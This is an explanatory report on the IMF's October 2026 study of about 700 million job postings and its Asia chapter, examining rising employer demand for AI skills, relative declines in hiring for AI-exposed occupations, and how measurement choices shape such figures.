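# Employer demand for AI skills in the IMF's October 2026 study of job postings

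## What job postings can show about demand for AI skills

In October 2026, researchers at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) published a study of about 700 million job postings from 110 economies. They found that employers increasingly ask for skills in artificial intelligence (AI), while hiring is falling in the occupations most exposed to AI. They concluded that workers need digital education and reskilling, or training for different tasks or a different occupation.

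One half of that finding concerns what advertisements ask for, and the other concerns how many advertisements there are. Both can be true of the same occupation in the same year, even though they seem to conflict. Neither measures how many people are in work.

### From advertisement to data

A job posting is an online advertisement for a vacancy, placed on a company's careers page or a job board. It includes a job title, a description of the work, a list of requirements and sometimes a wage. Data firms collect postings by scraping, which means using programs to copy web pages in bulk. Lightcast, one of the main suppliers, scrapes more than 220,000 websites, according to Jaumotte, Kim and colleagues (2026) in *Bridging Skill Gaps for the Future*, a separate and smaller IMF study published in January. Because the same advertisement often appears on several sites, Lightcast removes duplicates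 by comparing the job title, employer, location and other details with postings from the last 60 days. It also assigns each posting a standard job title, an occupation, an industry and a set of skills from its own catalog. The skills for a data analyst posting might include communication, problem-solving and the programming languages SQL and Python.

Researchers can link job postings to AI through the occupation or through the text of the posting. Audoly, Guerin and Topa (2026), in *Do Job Postings Show Early Labor Market Effects of AI?*, a study from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, combined Lightcast's American postings with a measure of how exposed each occupation is to AI. Under such a measure, every posting for an accountant gets the same score, whether or not it mentions AI. AI skills are instead identified from the text. A posting for a programmer that never mentions AI therefore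 still counts toward hiring in an exposed occupation, and a posting for a gardener who can use ChatGPT counts toward demand for AI skills.

A posting also differs from a vacancy, a hire and a job. A vacancy is a position an employer wants to fill. A hospital may run one advertisement for ten nurses, and a builder may fill a vacancy through a cousin without advertising at all. A posting may not lead to a hire, because the employer may call off the search before anyone accepts an offer. If someone is hired, the job can last for decades after the advertisement has gone.

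This last difference matters because postings follow turnover as well as growth. If a café with 20 workers loses and replaces half its staff in a year, it posts ten advertisements and still ends the year with 20 workers. An accounting firm with 20 workers that loses nobody posts no advertisements and also ends with 20. Similarly, if people in an occupation become nervous and stop changing employers, postings there will fall even though nobody has lost a job. Jaumotte and colleagues mention turnover as one reason why postings and employment differ. When they reweighted postings to match the occupations people work in, the share listing at least one recently emerged skill (of any kind, not only AI) dropped by about 2 percentage points in the advanced economies they studied and by roughly 10 in South Africa, where online advertisements are especially unrepresentative of employment.

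Job postings contain the employer's own description of the worker it wants, written when the search begins. Payroll records seldom include this information. But an employer may list AI skills to look modern, or leave them out because it takes them for granted.

### Exposure and complementarity

AI exposure is how far AI could perform or assist with the tasks or abilities an occupation requires. The IMF used an index that Pizzinelli and others built in 2023 for its work on Asia. Lee (2026), in *IMF 아시아 AI 일자리 보고서*, a Korean commentary on that work, describes the index as a rating of how well AI can imitate the abilities an occupation needs. The rating does not account for whether any employer has bought AI software or would save money by using it.

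At the IMF's annual meetings in October 2026, Divya Kirti, an economist in its Asia and Pacific Department, said that AI helps a great deal with writing code, as 林 (2026) reports from Taiwan in *IMF談亞洲徵才*. Kirti said AI has less to contribute to managing relations with business partners or suppliers, because that work depends on dealings between people. A supplier manager presumably still has some exposure to AI, since the job also involves emails and contracts, but a language model can produce less of that work than of a programmer's.

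The IMF uses a second measure, complementarity, for how far AI is likely to support the workers in an occupation instead of replacing them. Either can happen in an occupation with high exposure. For example, judges and data-entry clerks both spend much of the day on text, which AI handles well. But a judge has to answer for the ruling, and few societies would let software pass sentence unsupervised, so a tool that finds precedents and drafts paragraphs mostly makes the judge faster. A clerk is employed to produce records, so there is much less reason to employ one once software can produce them.

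Jaumotte and colleagues combine the two measures to sort occupations into three groups:

- high exposure and high complementarity, where the judge would belong
- high exposure and low complementarity, where the clerk would belong
- low exposure, which they do not divide further

The share of jobs that AI complements differs between countries and is relatively low in Asia's emerging economies, according to the IMF's *How Artificial Intelligence Will Affect Asia’s Economies* (2025).

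Even high complementarity does not guarantee more jobs. If AI lets each lawyer handle twice as many cases and the number of cases stays the same, the country needs half as many lawyers. Jaumotte and colleagues point out that employment in legal services could still grow if lower fees lead people to use those services more. Neither index includes information about how customers will respond to lower prices, so neither can be used to predict whether employment will rise or fall.

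### The estimate that 40 percent of jobs are exposed

The IMF's best-known figure on this subject is that about 40 percent of jobs worldwide are exposed to AI. Its managing director, Kristalina Georgieva, used the figure in January 2026, in *New Skills and AI Are Reshaping the Future of Work*, and again at the October meetings in Bangkok. She explained that AI could augment, downgrade or eliminate these jobs over time (Liu 2026, *AI reshapes global labor market, opens new paths to entrepreneurship*), so the figure includes people who may work faster with AI as well as people who may have to look for other work.

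The 40 percent exposure figure is therefore not a forecast of job losses, and it has no date attached. Nor is it the share of workers who use AI today or the share of all work that AI could do. The share of jobs with high exposure and low complementarity is a better guide to how many are at risk. Jaumotte and colleagues put that share at about 30 percent of total employment in the United States, and they put exposure in advanced economies as a whole at 60 percent. If the United States is typical, roughly half of the exposed jobs in advanced economies are in this more vulnerable group.

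Press reports have not always kept these distinctions. Fore (2026), in *IMF chief warns AI's 'slow-moving tsunami' is coming*, writes that the 40 percent of jobs "will be" augmented, downgraded or eliminated, which is firmer than Liu's "could". The same article quotes Georgieva calling it a myth that AI is shrinking demand for people. She said AI is shifting that demand for now, though this may change. The headline of a Nigerian report republished by allAfrica (2026) gives 60 percent as the share of jobs affected worldwide, but the text correctly assigns that figure to advanced economies.

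The estimate for low-income countries was 28 percent in the January study and 23 percent in Georgieva's October remarks. She attributed the lower figure in poorer countries to slower adoption of AI, according to allAfrica. But an index built from abilities gives an occupation the same score whether or not local firms have adopted AI, so that explanation fits poorly. A more likely reason is that fewer people in poor countries work in offices and more of them farm.

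### Building AI and using AI

"AI skills" can mean AI-building skills, which are needed to develop AI systems, or AI-using skills, which are needed to work with existing AI tools. A company might want an engineer who can train a model with PyTorch, a software library for machine learning, which is a building skill, or a marketing assistant who can draft advertisements with ChatGPT, which is a using skill. In the American postings from 2024 that listed AI skills, Jaumotte and colleagues found that about half mentioned only using skills, a quarter only building skills, and a quarter both.

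In Kirti's account, as 林 relates it, the AI-using skills employers want include basic AI literacy for everyday work, more specialized abilities such as writing prompts and running AI agents (programs that carry out tasks in several steps), and the ability to combine AI with a company's internal data and knowledge. Basic literacy may take an afternoon to learn, while learning to combine AI with a company's data and knowledge probably requires years in the company, or at least in its industry.

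Studies differ on where using AI ends and developing it begins. Jaumotte and colleagues list PyTorch among the skills of AI developers. The Asian Development Bank also separates using AI from developing it, in a working paper that 林 summarizes, but it counts work with machine-learning libraries as use. An advertisement asking for PyTorch could therefore count as demand for developers in the IMF study and for users in the bank's. Both teams used language models for the sorting. The IMF team had a small version of ChatGPT classify each recently emerged skill as developer, user or unrelated to AI, while the bank's researchers had a model classify the postings and two people check a sample.

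According to allAfrica, Georgieva cited an IMF study in which about 10 percent of American jobs already required advanced AI skills. The January study contains a similar number, but it is the share of postings in advanced economies that list any recently emerged skill, including social media management and remote health care. Just under 5 percent of American postings listed AI skills in 2025. If she meant that study, allAfrica's report confused postings with jobs and new skills with AI skills, and its figure is roughly double the share of American postings that listed AI skills.

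### A rising share in a shrinking total

Researchers often measure demand for AI skills as the share of an occupation's postings that list them. That share can rise because more postings list AI skills or because the total number of postings falls. The invented numbers below describe one exposed occupation in two successive years. A third column shows what the second year would have looked like if the number of postings listing AI skills had not changed.

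| | First year | Second year | Second year, if AI-skill postings had not changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All postings | 1,000 | 900 | 900 |
| Asking for AI skills | 50 | 90 | 50 |
| Not asking for AI skills | 950 | 810 | 850 |
| Share asking for AI skills | 5% | 10% | 5.6% |

Between the first year and the second, the share of postings that ask for AI skills doubles from 5 to 10 percent, but the total number of postings falls by 100. Postings that ask for AI skills rise by 40, which makes up for less than a third of the drop of 140 in other postings. A reporter could truthfully write that demand for AI skills in this occupation has doubled relative to everything else employers want, even though employers are advertising fewer positions.

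In the last column, the number of postings that ask for AI skills stays at 50, but their share rises from 5 percent to 5.6 percent because total postings fall from 1,000 to 900. The share could rise even if demand for AI skills fell. With 46 such postings out of 900, four fewer than in the first year, it would be 5.1 percent. The share rises whenever postings that ask for AI skills grow faster, or shrink more slowly, than postings as a whole.

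Knowing the counts as well as the share solves this problem, but it doesn't show whether the 40 extra postings with AI skills are for new positions or for old ones with reworded advertisements. A company that used to look for an analyst may now look for an analyst who can use ChatGPT. If all 40 are reworded, then the fall of 140 in the other postings consists of those 40 and 100 that employers stopped publishing, and the AI skills have created no openings. To find out, a researcher would have to compare what individual employers advertised before and after.

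The loss of 100 postings also needs a comparison. It would be weak evidence about AI if a recession had cut postings in every occupation by a tenth, and stronger evidence if postings in less exposed occupations had held steady. Economists therefore often look for a relative decline, which is a fall in postings for one group of occupations compared with another. Audoly and colleagues, for instance, tested whether American postings in exposed occupations had fallen disproportionately since ChatGPT's release in late 2022. A relative decline can occur even while postings in exposed occupations are growing, if postings in other occupations are growing faster.

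## What the IMF study of 110 economies found

The IMF's study of 110 economies found that demand for AI skills rose and hiring in the most exposed occupations fell. Only an outline of the study is available. It includes the scale of the data and the authors' advice, but not the study's title, its authors' names, the size of either change, the years covered or the margin of error.

The study's standing within the IMF is also unclear. The IMF publishes working papers and staff discussion notes as the views of the people who wrote them, not of its board or management. A chapter of the *World Economic Outlook*, the IMF's twice-yearly flagship report, would carry more institutional weight.

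### Two figures that belong to other studies

Two other IMF figures, both about 10 percent, appeared in press reports that autumn and are easy to mistake for results of this study.

Liu reports from the Bangkok meetings that Kirti put the drop in employers' demand at roughly 10 percent for the jobs AI can help with most. Liu names no region, but 林 makes clear that Kirti meant Asian postings and a fall relative to occupations where AI is less useful. The figure matches one in an IMF chapter on 19 Asian economies, which Lee says used about 40 million postings, a small fraction of 700 million.

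The other figure appears in *Tackling AI's Labor Paradox* (Daly, 2026), which says a recent IMF study found that about 10 percent of jobs are better-paid, skilled ones that did not exist before. This looks like a garbled version of the January study's finding that about 10 percent of postings in advanced economies listed a recently emerged skill. A posting can list a new skill without being for a new job, as when a hospital adds remote consultations to an advertisement for a nurse.

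### What the missing details would change

The 700 million postings average about 6.4 million for each of the 110 economies, but they are surely spread very unevenly, since employers in large, rich countries advertise far more online. If the study pooled all the postings, its results mostly describe those countries. If it gave each economy equal weight, a country with a few thousand online advertisements counts as much as the United States. A breakdown by income group would help.

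The starting year also matters because employers in many countries advertised unusually heavily in 2021 and 2022, as economies reopened after the pandemic. A fall measured from that peak would partly be a return to normal. And if hiring in exposed occupations was already falling before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, chatbots can't have started the decline. For AI skills, the most important figure is the starting share of postings, since a rise from 1 to 2 percent and a rise from 10 to 20 percent are both doublings.

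Without counts, it is impossible to tell whether the new demand for AI skills makes up for the lost postings. The number of postings may not even have fallen, since the reported decline may be relative.

The IMF study also connects AI with new career pathways. The result most likely to support this is the growth in demand for AI skills, which suggests that some employers have openings for people who learn them. But a career pathway involves workers moving between jobs, for example from working in a call center to testing chatbots. Postings don't follow people from one job to the next, so they can't show how many workers make such a move, or whether the people who lose work in exposed occupations get the new openings.

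### Explanations that fit both findings

Employers may need fewer people because each one does more with AI. For example, a translation agency that used to employ ten translators might now employ six, who correct drafts from a language model. It would advertise less often, and its ads would ask for experience with the tool. Kirti's reading of the Asian data is similar. Liu reports Kirti as saying that employers still want people in exposed jobs but "now want workers that can use AI to do more".

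AI may also create tasks that need people. *Inside the AI Revolution*, an article by LinkUp, a supplier of job-posting data, gives the example of the forward-deployed engineer, who works inside a client's organization. The software company Palantir created the role in the mid-2000s, and AI companies have revived it because they need people to fit AI to each client's data and workflows. If such tasks appear in different occupations from the ones losing work, demand for AI skills can rise while hiring in many exposed occupations falls.

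The same article summarizes a March 2026 working paper by the economists Faezeh Khosravi and Elaine Liu, who analyzed 77.8 million postings from 186 countries between 2021 and mid-2025. They found that after ChatGPT appeared, firms changed what they hired for more than how much they hired. The employers most exposed to AI did not necessarily post fewer jobs. This result and the IMF finding can both hold, because Khosravi and Liu looked at exposed employers, while the IMF result concerns exposed occupations. If a bank replaces 50 advertisements for clerks with 50 for branch advisers, its total number of postings stays the same, but postings for clerks fall.

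Another possible explanation is that employers are adding AI terms to advertisements for jobs that haven't changed. An accounting firm, for example, can easily add "familiarity with AI tools" to its usual text. This would explain the rise in advertised AI skills but not the fall in hiring, which would need a separate cause, such as a general slowdown. Audoly and colleagues found that overall hiring in the United States had slowed since ChatGPT's release, with little sign of a distinct decline due to AI.

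Some evidence suggests that the jobs themselves are changing. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) measures AI exposure by the tasks in each posting, instead of giving every posting in an occupation the same score. Exposure fell most in the occupations that started with the most exposed tasks, and within those occupations it fell most in junior postings. If employers had only added the name of a chatbot, the other tasks listed should have stayed the same. Part of the pattern may be arithmetic, though, because an occupation with few exposed tasks has few to lose. Employers may also have stopped listing tasks that they still expect new hires to do.

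### Which explanations a study of postings can separate

Studies in this field usually compare occupations that are more and less exposed to AI, which controls for any slowdown that affects all occupations equally. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas made this comparison within industries, so that they would not mistake a slump in the technology industry for an effect of AI. But this does not rule out overhiring in a particular occupation. If banks, retailers and hospitals all hired too many programmers in 2021 and then cut back, programmers would fall behind other occupations in every industry, even without AI.

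*Labor Demand in the Age of Generative AI*, a World Bank paper by Liu, Wang and Yu on American job postings, compares occupations that are similarly exposed to generative AI but differ in how easily it could replace workers. If postings fall mainly where replacement is easy, AI replacing workers becomes a better explanation than a general slump in office work.

None of these comparisons can show whether the remaining advertisements describe different work. Tracking each employer's advertisements over time would not show this either without figures for headcount and output. Those figures would distinguish the translation agency, where a smaller staff produces as much as before, from an agency that merely reworded its advertisements and has the same staff doing the same tasks.

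## What the IMF found in 19 Asian economies

The IMF's results for Asia include much of the detail missing from the outline of the 110-economy study. They appeared on October 15, 2026, in the chapter "Labor Markets in Asia: Challenges and Opportunities in the AI Era" of the IMF's *Regional Economic Outlook* for Asia and the Pacific. The IMF counted about 40 million online job postings, monthly through April 2026, in 19 economies ranging from low-income to advanced. It found that demand for workers in occupations more exposed to AI had fallen by nearly 10 percent relative to less exposed ones since ChatGPT's launch. The gap then stopped widening, even though AI kept improving.

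The two studies may share data. Kirti gave a talk about the chapter on October 12, and the Thai news site bangkokbiznews (2026) reported that the results on AI skills came from an analysis of 700 million postings. The 110-economy study used that many postings, so Kirti seems to have taken the hiring results from the Asian postings and the skill results from the global ones. If the 700 million postings include the 40 million Asian ones, the studies' agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between separate samples would be. It is unknown whether the studies have any authors in common.

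### Comparing occupations in the same country, industry and month

The IMF compared the number of postings for more and less exposed occupations within the same country, industry and month, according to Lee. For Malaysian banks in March 2025, for example, it would compare advertisements for programmers with those for people who manage relations with suppliers. It would then combine the results with those for other countries, industries and months. This keeps a slump in one country or industry from being mistaken for an effect of AI. The Dallas Fed's comparison within industries does the same for industry slumps.

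This method assumes that the two groups of occupations would have kept moving together without AI. Nobody can observe that directly, but Lee reports that they had moved almost in parallel before November 2022. The decline in Asia therefore doesn't look like the continuation of an older trend.

The IMF also adjusted for how easily people can do each occupation's work from home. Many occupations exposed to AI consist of computer work, which is well suited to remote working. Some employers hired heavily for remote jobs during the pandemic and cut back afterward, and without this adjustment the IMF might have attributed that decline to AI.

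Other causes could still affect exposed occupations in every industry at once. Lee points out that interest rates were high in 2024 and 2025 and growth was slowing. High borrowing costs hurt a bank as a whole, but they may hurt its software projects more, because a new app takes years to pay for itself and is easy to postpone.

The size of the measured decline also depends on what happens in the less exposed occupations. Suppose an employer that used to advertise 100 programming jobs and 100 supplier relations jobs moves five openings from the first group to the second. Programming postings fall by 5 percent and the total doesn't change, but programming postings fall by about 10 percent relative to supplier relations postings. If AI instead reduced hiring in both groups, the gap between them would understate the loss.

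The IMF assumes in its projections that AI has no effect on less exposed occupations, an assumption that, Lee reports, the IMF calls conservative. It is conservative if AI also reduces hiring in those occupations. But if they are gaining the openings that exposed occupations lose, the assumption overstates the overall loss.

### A decline that stopped

Little changed in the first year or so after ChatGPT's release, but exposed occupations began to fall behind in 2024 and 2025. webindia123's *AI reshapes labour demand across Asia, posing challenges for job creation* (2026) dates this decline from ChatGPT's launch, the starting point for the comparison, while Kirti dated the same decline to those two years, when most of it occurred. bangkokbiznews applies the 10 percent figure to programming in particular, but Lee and webindia123 apply it to exposed occupations as a group, so programming was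 probably Kirti's example. As bangkokbiznews notes, the figure doesn't mean that employers laid off 10 percent of the workers in these occupations.

To compare hiring with the progress of AI, the IMF used a measure from METR, a research organization that rates AI models by the length of the tasks they can complete. The length is the time a person would need. Kirti gave examples in the talk:

- When ChatGPT was new, AI could handle tasks that take a person a few seconds, such as basic arithmetic questions.
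- Later it could find and fix errors in code, which might take a person an hour.
- By 2026 it could do a day's work, such as building a machine-learning model to find out what drives a company's sales.

Lee reports that the decline in hiring appeared around the time AI could manage hour-long tasks. It did not deepen as AI progressed to day-long tasks. According to China Daily's *Asia-Pacific urged to ready workers for AI* (2026), Krishna Srinivasan, director of the IMF's Asia and Pacific Department, took this to mean that AI is "reshaping work more than eliminating it".

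That is one reasonable interpretation, and the IMF supports it with evidence on skills and individual firms. But METR measures what AI models can do in tests, which may be far ahead of what employers in Asia use them for. If most companies in early 2026 were still giving AI the tasks it could handle in 2024, hiring would have leveled off no matter how good the newest models were. Hiring could fall again when those companies catch up.

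The leveling off may also mean that AI contributed less to the decline than the timing suggests. If AI were steadily replacing workers, the gap should have grown as AI improved. A single shock, such as higher interest rates, could open a 10 percent gap that then stops growing. The IMF's data can't easily separate these possibilities, because AI improved throughout the period in every country at once.

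A stable gap in postings can keep reducing employment. Suppose an invented occupation has 1,000 workers, a tenth of whom leave each year, and employers who used to hire 100 replacements a year now hire 90. The occupation has 990 workers after one year, about 960 after five and about 935 after ten, and it slowly approaches 900. Hiring fell only once, but employment is still falling a decade later. According to Lee, the IMF expects the effects to build up slowly for this reason.

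### Prompts, documents and agents

The IMF's first explanation for the leveling off is that employers began to want new skills from people in exposed occupations. Lee and webindia123 both name three skills that became more common in postings:

- **Prompt design** is writing instructions that get useful results from a language model.
- **Retrieval-augmented generation** connects a model to a company's documents. When an employee asks about the refund policy, for example, a program searches the documents for relevant passages and gives them to the model along with the question. The model can then answer from the company's own rules instead of from whatever it learned in training.
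- **Building AI agents** could mean, for example, setting up a model to read an invoice, check it against the order and prepare the payment.

Kirti's three broader groups were basic literacy, specialized use such as prompt design, and combining AI with a company's own knowledge, which would include retrieval-augmented generation. Kirti explained that many companies have never been able to fully use the large amounts of data and knowledge they have built up, so someone who can connect AI to that material could make the whole company more productive.

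These groups don't match the division between AI-using and AI-building skills. An office worker can learn to write better prompts without any programming. Connecting a model to thousands of confidential documents usually takes an engineer, who has to decide how the search works and which files each employee may see. Postings that mention agents are also ambiguous. bangkokbiznews describes the skill as understanding agents, whereas webindia123 describes it as developing them. Counting both as demand for AI skills would combine jobs that need very different amounts of training.

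Bangkokbiznews reports that demand for AI skills was about twice as high in the occupations AI affects most as in other occupations. "Twice as high" may refer to how fast demand grew rather than its level, because 林 describes a slide from the same talk as showing the change in demand since ChatGPT's release. If the figure is based on shares of postings, the fall in total postings explains little of the difference, because a 10 percent fall raises such a share by only about a ninth. Most of the difference would have to come from what employers wrote in their advertisements.

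### Firms that ask for AI skills

The IMF's other explanation comes from comparing firms. Lee and webindia123 both report that about 6 percent of firms in Asia ask for AI skills in their postings, and that these firms' demand for workers grew faster than other firms' did. The difference also appeared within exposed occupations. Lee notes that the 6 percent is a lower bound on how many firms use AI, because firms can use it without mentioning it in their advertisements.

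Demand for workers in occupations exposed to AI held up better at firms asking for AI skills than at their competitors. This is evidence against the idea that companies adopt AI mainly to replace staff, because firms doing that would be expected to cut back on these occupations faster than their competitors.

This finding does not show that AI skills caused the growth. A company that is already growing has money to try new tools and posts more job advertisements in which it can mention them, so its growth could explain its interest in AI.

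Something else could also cause both a firm's growth and its demand for AI skills. China Daily reports that strong global demand for semiconductors and AI infrastructure is supporting growth in the region, and that Malaysia and Singapore play a large part in the AI supply chain. A Malaysian chip company might hire more people because data centers are ordering more chips, and look for machine-learning engineers because its customers work on AI. The data would show a fast-growing firm that wants AI skills, even if those skills had contributed nothing to its growth.

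The method of counting firms could also create part of the pattern. If every advertisement had the same 2 percent chance of mentioning AI, a firm that published five would have about a 10 percent chance of mentioning it at least once, and a firm that published 100 would have about an 87 percent chance. Firms that hire more would then be more likely to count as wanting AI skills, only because they advertise more. The IMF could avoid this by sorting firms according to their early postings and measuring only their later growth.

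Even if AI did help these firms grow, they may have grown at the expense of others. Suppose one of two accounting firms in Manila adopts AI, lowers its prices and wins clients from the other. If it hires ten more accountants and its competitor hires 15 fewer, the city has five fewer openings for accountants even though the firm with AI is growing.

Something similar could explain how hiring in exposed occupations fell overall while firms that wanted AI skills did comparatively well. For example, if those firms published 20 of every 100 exposed postings and increased them to 22, a 10 percent fall in the total would mean that other firms cut theirs from 80 to 68. The decline would then be concentrated in firms that don't ask for AI skills, which would make it somewhat harder to attribute to AI. Those firms may be losing customers to competitors that use AI, or they may be using AI themselves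 without advertising for the skills. Their hiring may also have weakened for reasons unrelated to AI.

To test whether AI skills lead to growth, a researcher could track firms from before they first asked for these skills and compare them with similar firms that had been growing at the same rate. A stronger test would use a program that gave AI training or software to firms chosen by lottery, because chance would then decide which firms adopted AI.

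### Few workers change occupation

About 5 percent of workers change occupation in a year, according to Lee, and the IMF saw no movement toward less exposed work. This result presumably comes from surveys of workers, not job postings.

Lee considers this the most important part of the chapter and argues that the people affected by the 10 percent decline remain stuck where they are. But when an employer doesn't advertise a job, no worker loses one. Programmers with jobs may have little reason to leave. The people most affected may be graduates who would have become programmers. They wouldn't appear in a count of people who change occupation, because they have no earlier occupation to leave.

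A survey could also easily miss a small shift among the people who change occupation for other reasons. If 5 in 100 workers change occupation each year and one of those five does so because of AI, that is 1 percent of the workforce. In much of Asia, moving to less exposed work could also mean taking a worse job, and few accountants would go into farming because of AI. webindia123 reports that many workers in the emerging economies are still in agriculture and other sectors with low exposure.

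The IMF concluded that the loss of hiring in exposed occupations has so far outweighed the new opportunities, Lee reports. This is less encouraging than Srinivasan's remark suggests, though the two are compatible. Employers still want people in exposed occupations, but they advertise fewer of these jobs than they would have if the occupations had kept pace with others, and growth at firms that want AI skills hasn't made up the difference.

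### The jobs Asia has yet to create

The IMF estimates that Asia needs about 150 million new jobs over the next ten years. Lee gives this figure for all of Asia and the Pacific, while bangkokbiznews gives it for the developing countries, which have to find work for growing numbers of young people. The IMF warned that in countries such as India, Indonesia and the Philippines, the jobs they still need to create are more exposed to AI than their current jobs. Factories there are more automated and hire fewer people than before, according to Lee, so these countries have been counting on office and service work, where AI is most useful.

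Some of these economies already have too few jobs for their graduates. Lee, citing the chapter, reports that graduate unemployment is close to 30 percent in some emerging economies, and that about 70 percent of graduates in the Philippines work in jobs that don't require a degree. These problems probably have causes older than AI, but slower hiring in office occupations would make them harder to solve.

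Aging countries have the opposite problem of a shrinking workforce. The IMF expects AI to help fill the gap if these countries manage the short-term disruption. But a country can be short of workers overall while its young people find it harder to get a first job, as in South Korea. The chapter has no separate figures for Korea, but Lee cites an analysis by the Bank of Korea, the country's central bank, of employment between July 2022 and July 2025. Jobs held by people aged 15 to 29 fell by 211,000, and 98.6 percent of that loss was in industries with high AI exposure. Jobs held by people in their fifties rose by 209,000.

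The Korean figures count jobs, so they avoid some of the problems with postings. But the number of young Koreans is also falling, which would reduce the number of jobs they hold even without AI. Lee adds that Korean experts disagree about how much of the loss AI caused and how to measure it.

There is less evidence for the poorest of the 19 economies. The effect on hiring looks small there, and Lee points out that this could be because few employers use AI or because few advertise online.

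According to Lee, the IMF described three possible futures. In the slowest, practical obstacles hold AI back and the labor market has time to adjust. In a faster one, the effects appear all at once in the next recession. The third is more disruptive and raises questions such as how to tax the profits from AI and who owns the know-how that workers pass on to it. Lee thinks the recession scenario is the most realistic, because companies try out AI while business is good and decide how many people they need when business turns bad. The data end in April 2026, before any downturn that could test this prediction.

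## How other counts of job postings compare

Researchers outside the IMF have looked for the same two changes in postings from dozens of countries. Those who counted AI skills found that employers ask for them more often than before, and most of those who tracked occupations exposed to AI found postings for them falling behind postings for other occupations. The researchers agree much less on how common AI skills are, or on whether exposed occupations were already falling behind before ChatGPT.

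### How many advertisements ask for AI skills

The OECD working paper *Emerging trends in AI skill demand across 14 OECD countries* found that employers sought AI skills in less than 1 percent of job postings between 2019 and 2022. It counted the skills needed to develop AI systems or work with them, and machine learning was the one employers wanted most.

The share has since risen above 1 percent in many countries. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual review that uses Lightcast's postings, puts it above 1 percent in 18 of the 22 economies for which it gives 2025 figures. In the United States, the share rose in every sector. It went from 7.8 to 13.2 percent in the information sector, which includes software and media, and from 0.8 to 1.3 percent in transportation and warehousing.

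*Skills That Pay* (2026), a study by Adrjan, Aoki and colleagues for the Asian Development Bank, covers postings on the job site Indeed. The researchers used GPT-4.1 mini, a language model, to sort each posting by the level of digital skill it required and by whether the job involved using AI, developing it or neither. Indeed Hiring Lab (2026), the site's research arm, reports that nearly 2 percent of postings at the intermediate digital level required AI use by the end of 2024, more than double the share when ChatGPT came out. At the advanced level, the share was almost 11 percent. About 28 percent of all postings were intermediate and 13 percent advanced, so roughly 2 percent of all postings required AI use, assuming hardly any at lower levels did.

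The highest figures come from Latin America. In *¿Qué trabajos se están creando en América Latina?*, written for the Inter-American Development Bank, Azuara and Jaramillo (2025) searched advertisements collected by Google Jobs for AI terms. They found such terms in between 2.5 and 4 percent of advertisements in 2022 and 2023, and in 7 percent in June 2025. The bank released an English edition, *What Jobs are Being Created in Latin America?*, in February 2026.

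But the total number of advertisements in the Latin American data fell by more than 60 percent in three years. If 3 percent of 1,000 advertisements mentioned AI at the start and 7 percent of the remaining 400 did at the end, the number mentioning AI fell from 30 to 28 even though the share more than doubled.

A World Bank report gives a global figure of 1.5 percent for 2021 to 2024. In 2024, more than 70 percent of the postings asking for AI skills were in high-income countries. The postings behind the IMF's global result may be just as concentrated in those countries.

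| Count | Places and years | Postings | What counts | Share of postings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Emerging trends in AI skill demand* | 14 OECD countries, 2019–2022 | Not stated | Skills to develop or work with AI | Under 1% |
| Stanford HAI | 22 economies, 2014–2025 | Lightcast | At least one skill on a list of more than 300 | 0.4% (Croatia) to 4.7% (Singapore) in 2025; United States 2.6% |
| Adrjan and colleagues | Australia, India, South Korea, Malaysia, Philippines, Singapore, 2019–2024 | About 6 million, Indeed | A language model's reading of the whole text | About 2% for AI use at the end of 2024 (estimated above) |
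| Azuara and Jaramillo | 15 Latin American countries, April 2022–June 2025 | 6.2 million, Google Jobs | Any term on a keyword list | 7% in June 2025 |
| World Bank | Worldwide, 2021–2024 | Not stated | AI skills, with generative AI also counted separately | 1.5%; generative AI 0.2% in 2024 |

### How the method changes the share

Business Today (2026) reports that the World Bank compared job postings from the first half of 2025 and found that the share mentioning AI skills was more than five times as high in rich countries as in middle-income ones. Most of the 15 Latin American countries are middle-income, so it is unlikely that employers there want AI skills almost three times as often as American employers do.

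The keyword list explains at least part of the difference. Besides "machine learning" and "ChatGPT", it includes "automation", "big data" and "data science". An advertisement for a technician to maintain automated packing machines would count as AI-related, and one that mentions AI only in a sentence about the company might too. Some detailed results also look odd. In Argentina, every advertisement that the program classified as being for an astronomer or a genetic counselor counted as AI-related. There can't have been many of those. The program matches the words of an advertisement to a list of American job titles, so it may also have put some in the wrong occupation.

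A language model can use context to distinguish "we are a leader in AI" from "you will use AI to draft reports", and it can recognize a requirement that doesn't use any expected term. But its mistakes are harder to trace, because nobody can look up which word triggered the decision. The human check of a sample in Adrjan and colleagues' study is therefore important. Borderline cases such as PyTorch would need a rule even if the model made no mistakes.

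The method can also change which country has the higher share. In the keyword count, 4 percent of Mexican advertisements and 2 percent of Chilean ones mention AI. In Lightcast's data for 2025, Chile's share is higher, at 2.4 percent compared with 1.4 percent in Mexico.

Indeed Hiring Lab reports that 5.8 percent of Australian job postings mentioned AI by the end of 2025, twice the share a year earlier. Lightcast's figure for all of 2025 is 1.8 percent. Timing explains some of the gap, but if Indeed's share rose steadily from 2.9 to 5.8 percent, it averaged over 4 percent for the year, still more than double Lightcast's. The rest of the gap must come from differences between the websites covered, or between mentioning AI and listing a recognized AI skill.

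Counts vary with the definition of an AI skill, even when the postings come from the same supplier. The IMF's January study and Stanford HAI both used Lightcast data, but the IMF study found AI skills in just under 5 percent of American postings in 2025, while Stanford HAI gives 2.6 percent. Half of the IMF study's American postings with AI skills asked only for AI-using skills, so counting only postings that ask for AI-building skills would cut its figure to about 2.5 percent. This is close to Stanford HAI's figure only by coincidence, because Stanford HAI's list also includes AI-using skills such as prompt engineering.

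Another OECD paper, *The supply, demand and characteristics of the AI workforce across OECD countries*, counts only workers who could develop and maintain AI systems. That definition is useful for a government that wants to know whether it has enough AI engineers, but it leaves out most of what has changed since 2022 in the skills office workers need to learn.

Lists of skills also need updating. Our World in Data's *Share of artificial intelligence jobs among all job postings* (2026) explains that a posting counts if it lists at least one AI skill and that Lightcast revises the list of skills every year. Lightcast's *The Stanford AI Index Report 2026* (2026) says the company added 24 skills in its latest revision, including a group for AI agents. Without the update, Lightcast would have missed much of the newest demand. The term "agentic AI" appeared in about 150 American postings in 2024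 and more than 16,000 in 2025. But more postings match a longer list, so researchers have to apply it to earlier years before comparing one year with another. Stanford HAI notes that such revisions have changed its historical counts but not the year-to-year trends.

### Where the fall in hiring agrees

The US study closest to the IMF's work on Asia is by Liu and colleagues at the World Bank, who analyzed 285 million Lightcast job postings from the start of 2018 to mid-2025. Among occupations similarly exposed to AI, postings in the half where AI could more easily replace workers fell by an average of 12 percent relative to the other half after ChatGPT's release. The gap grew from 6 percent in the first year to 18 percent by the third. It was largest in administrative support, at 40 percent.

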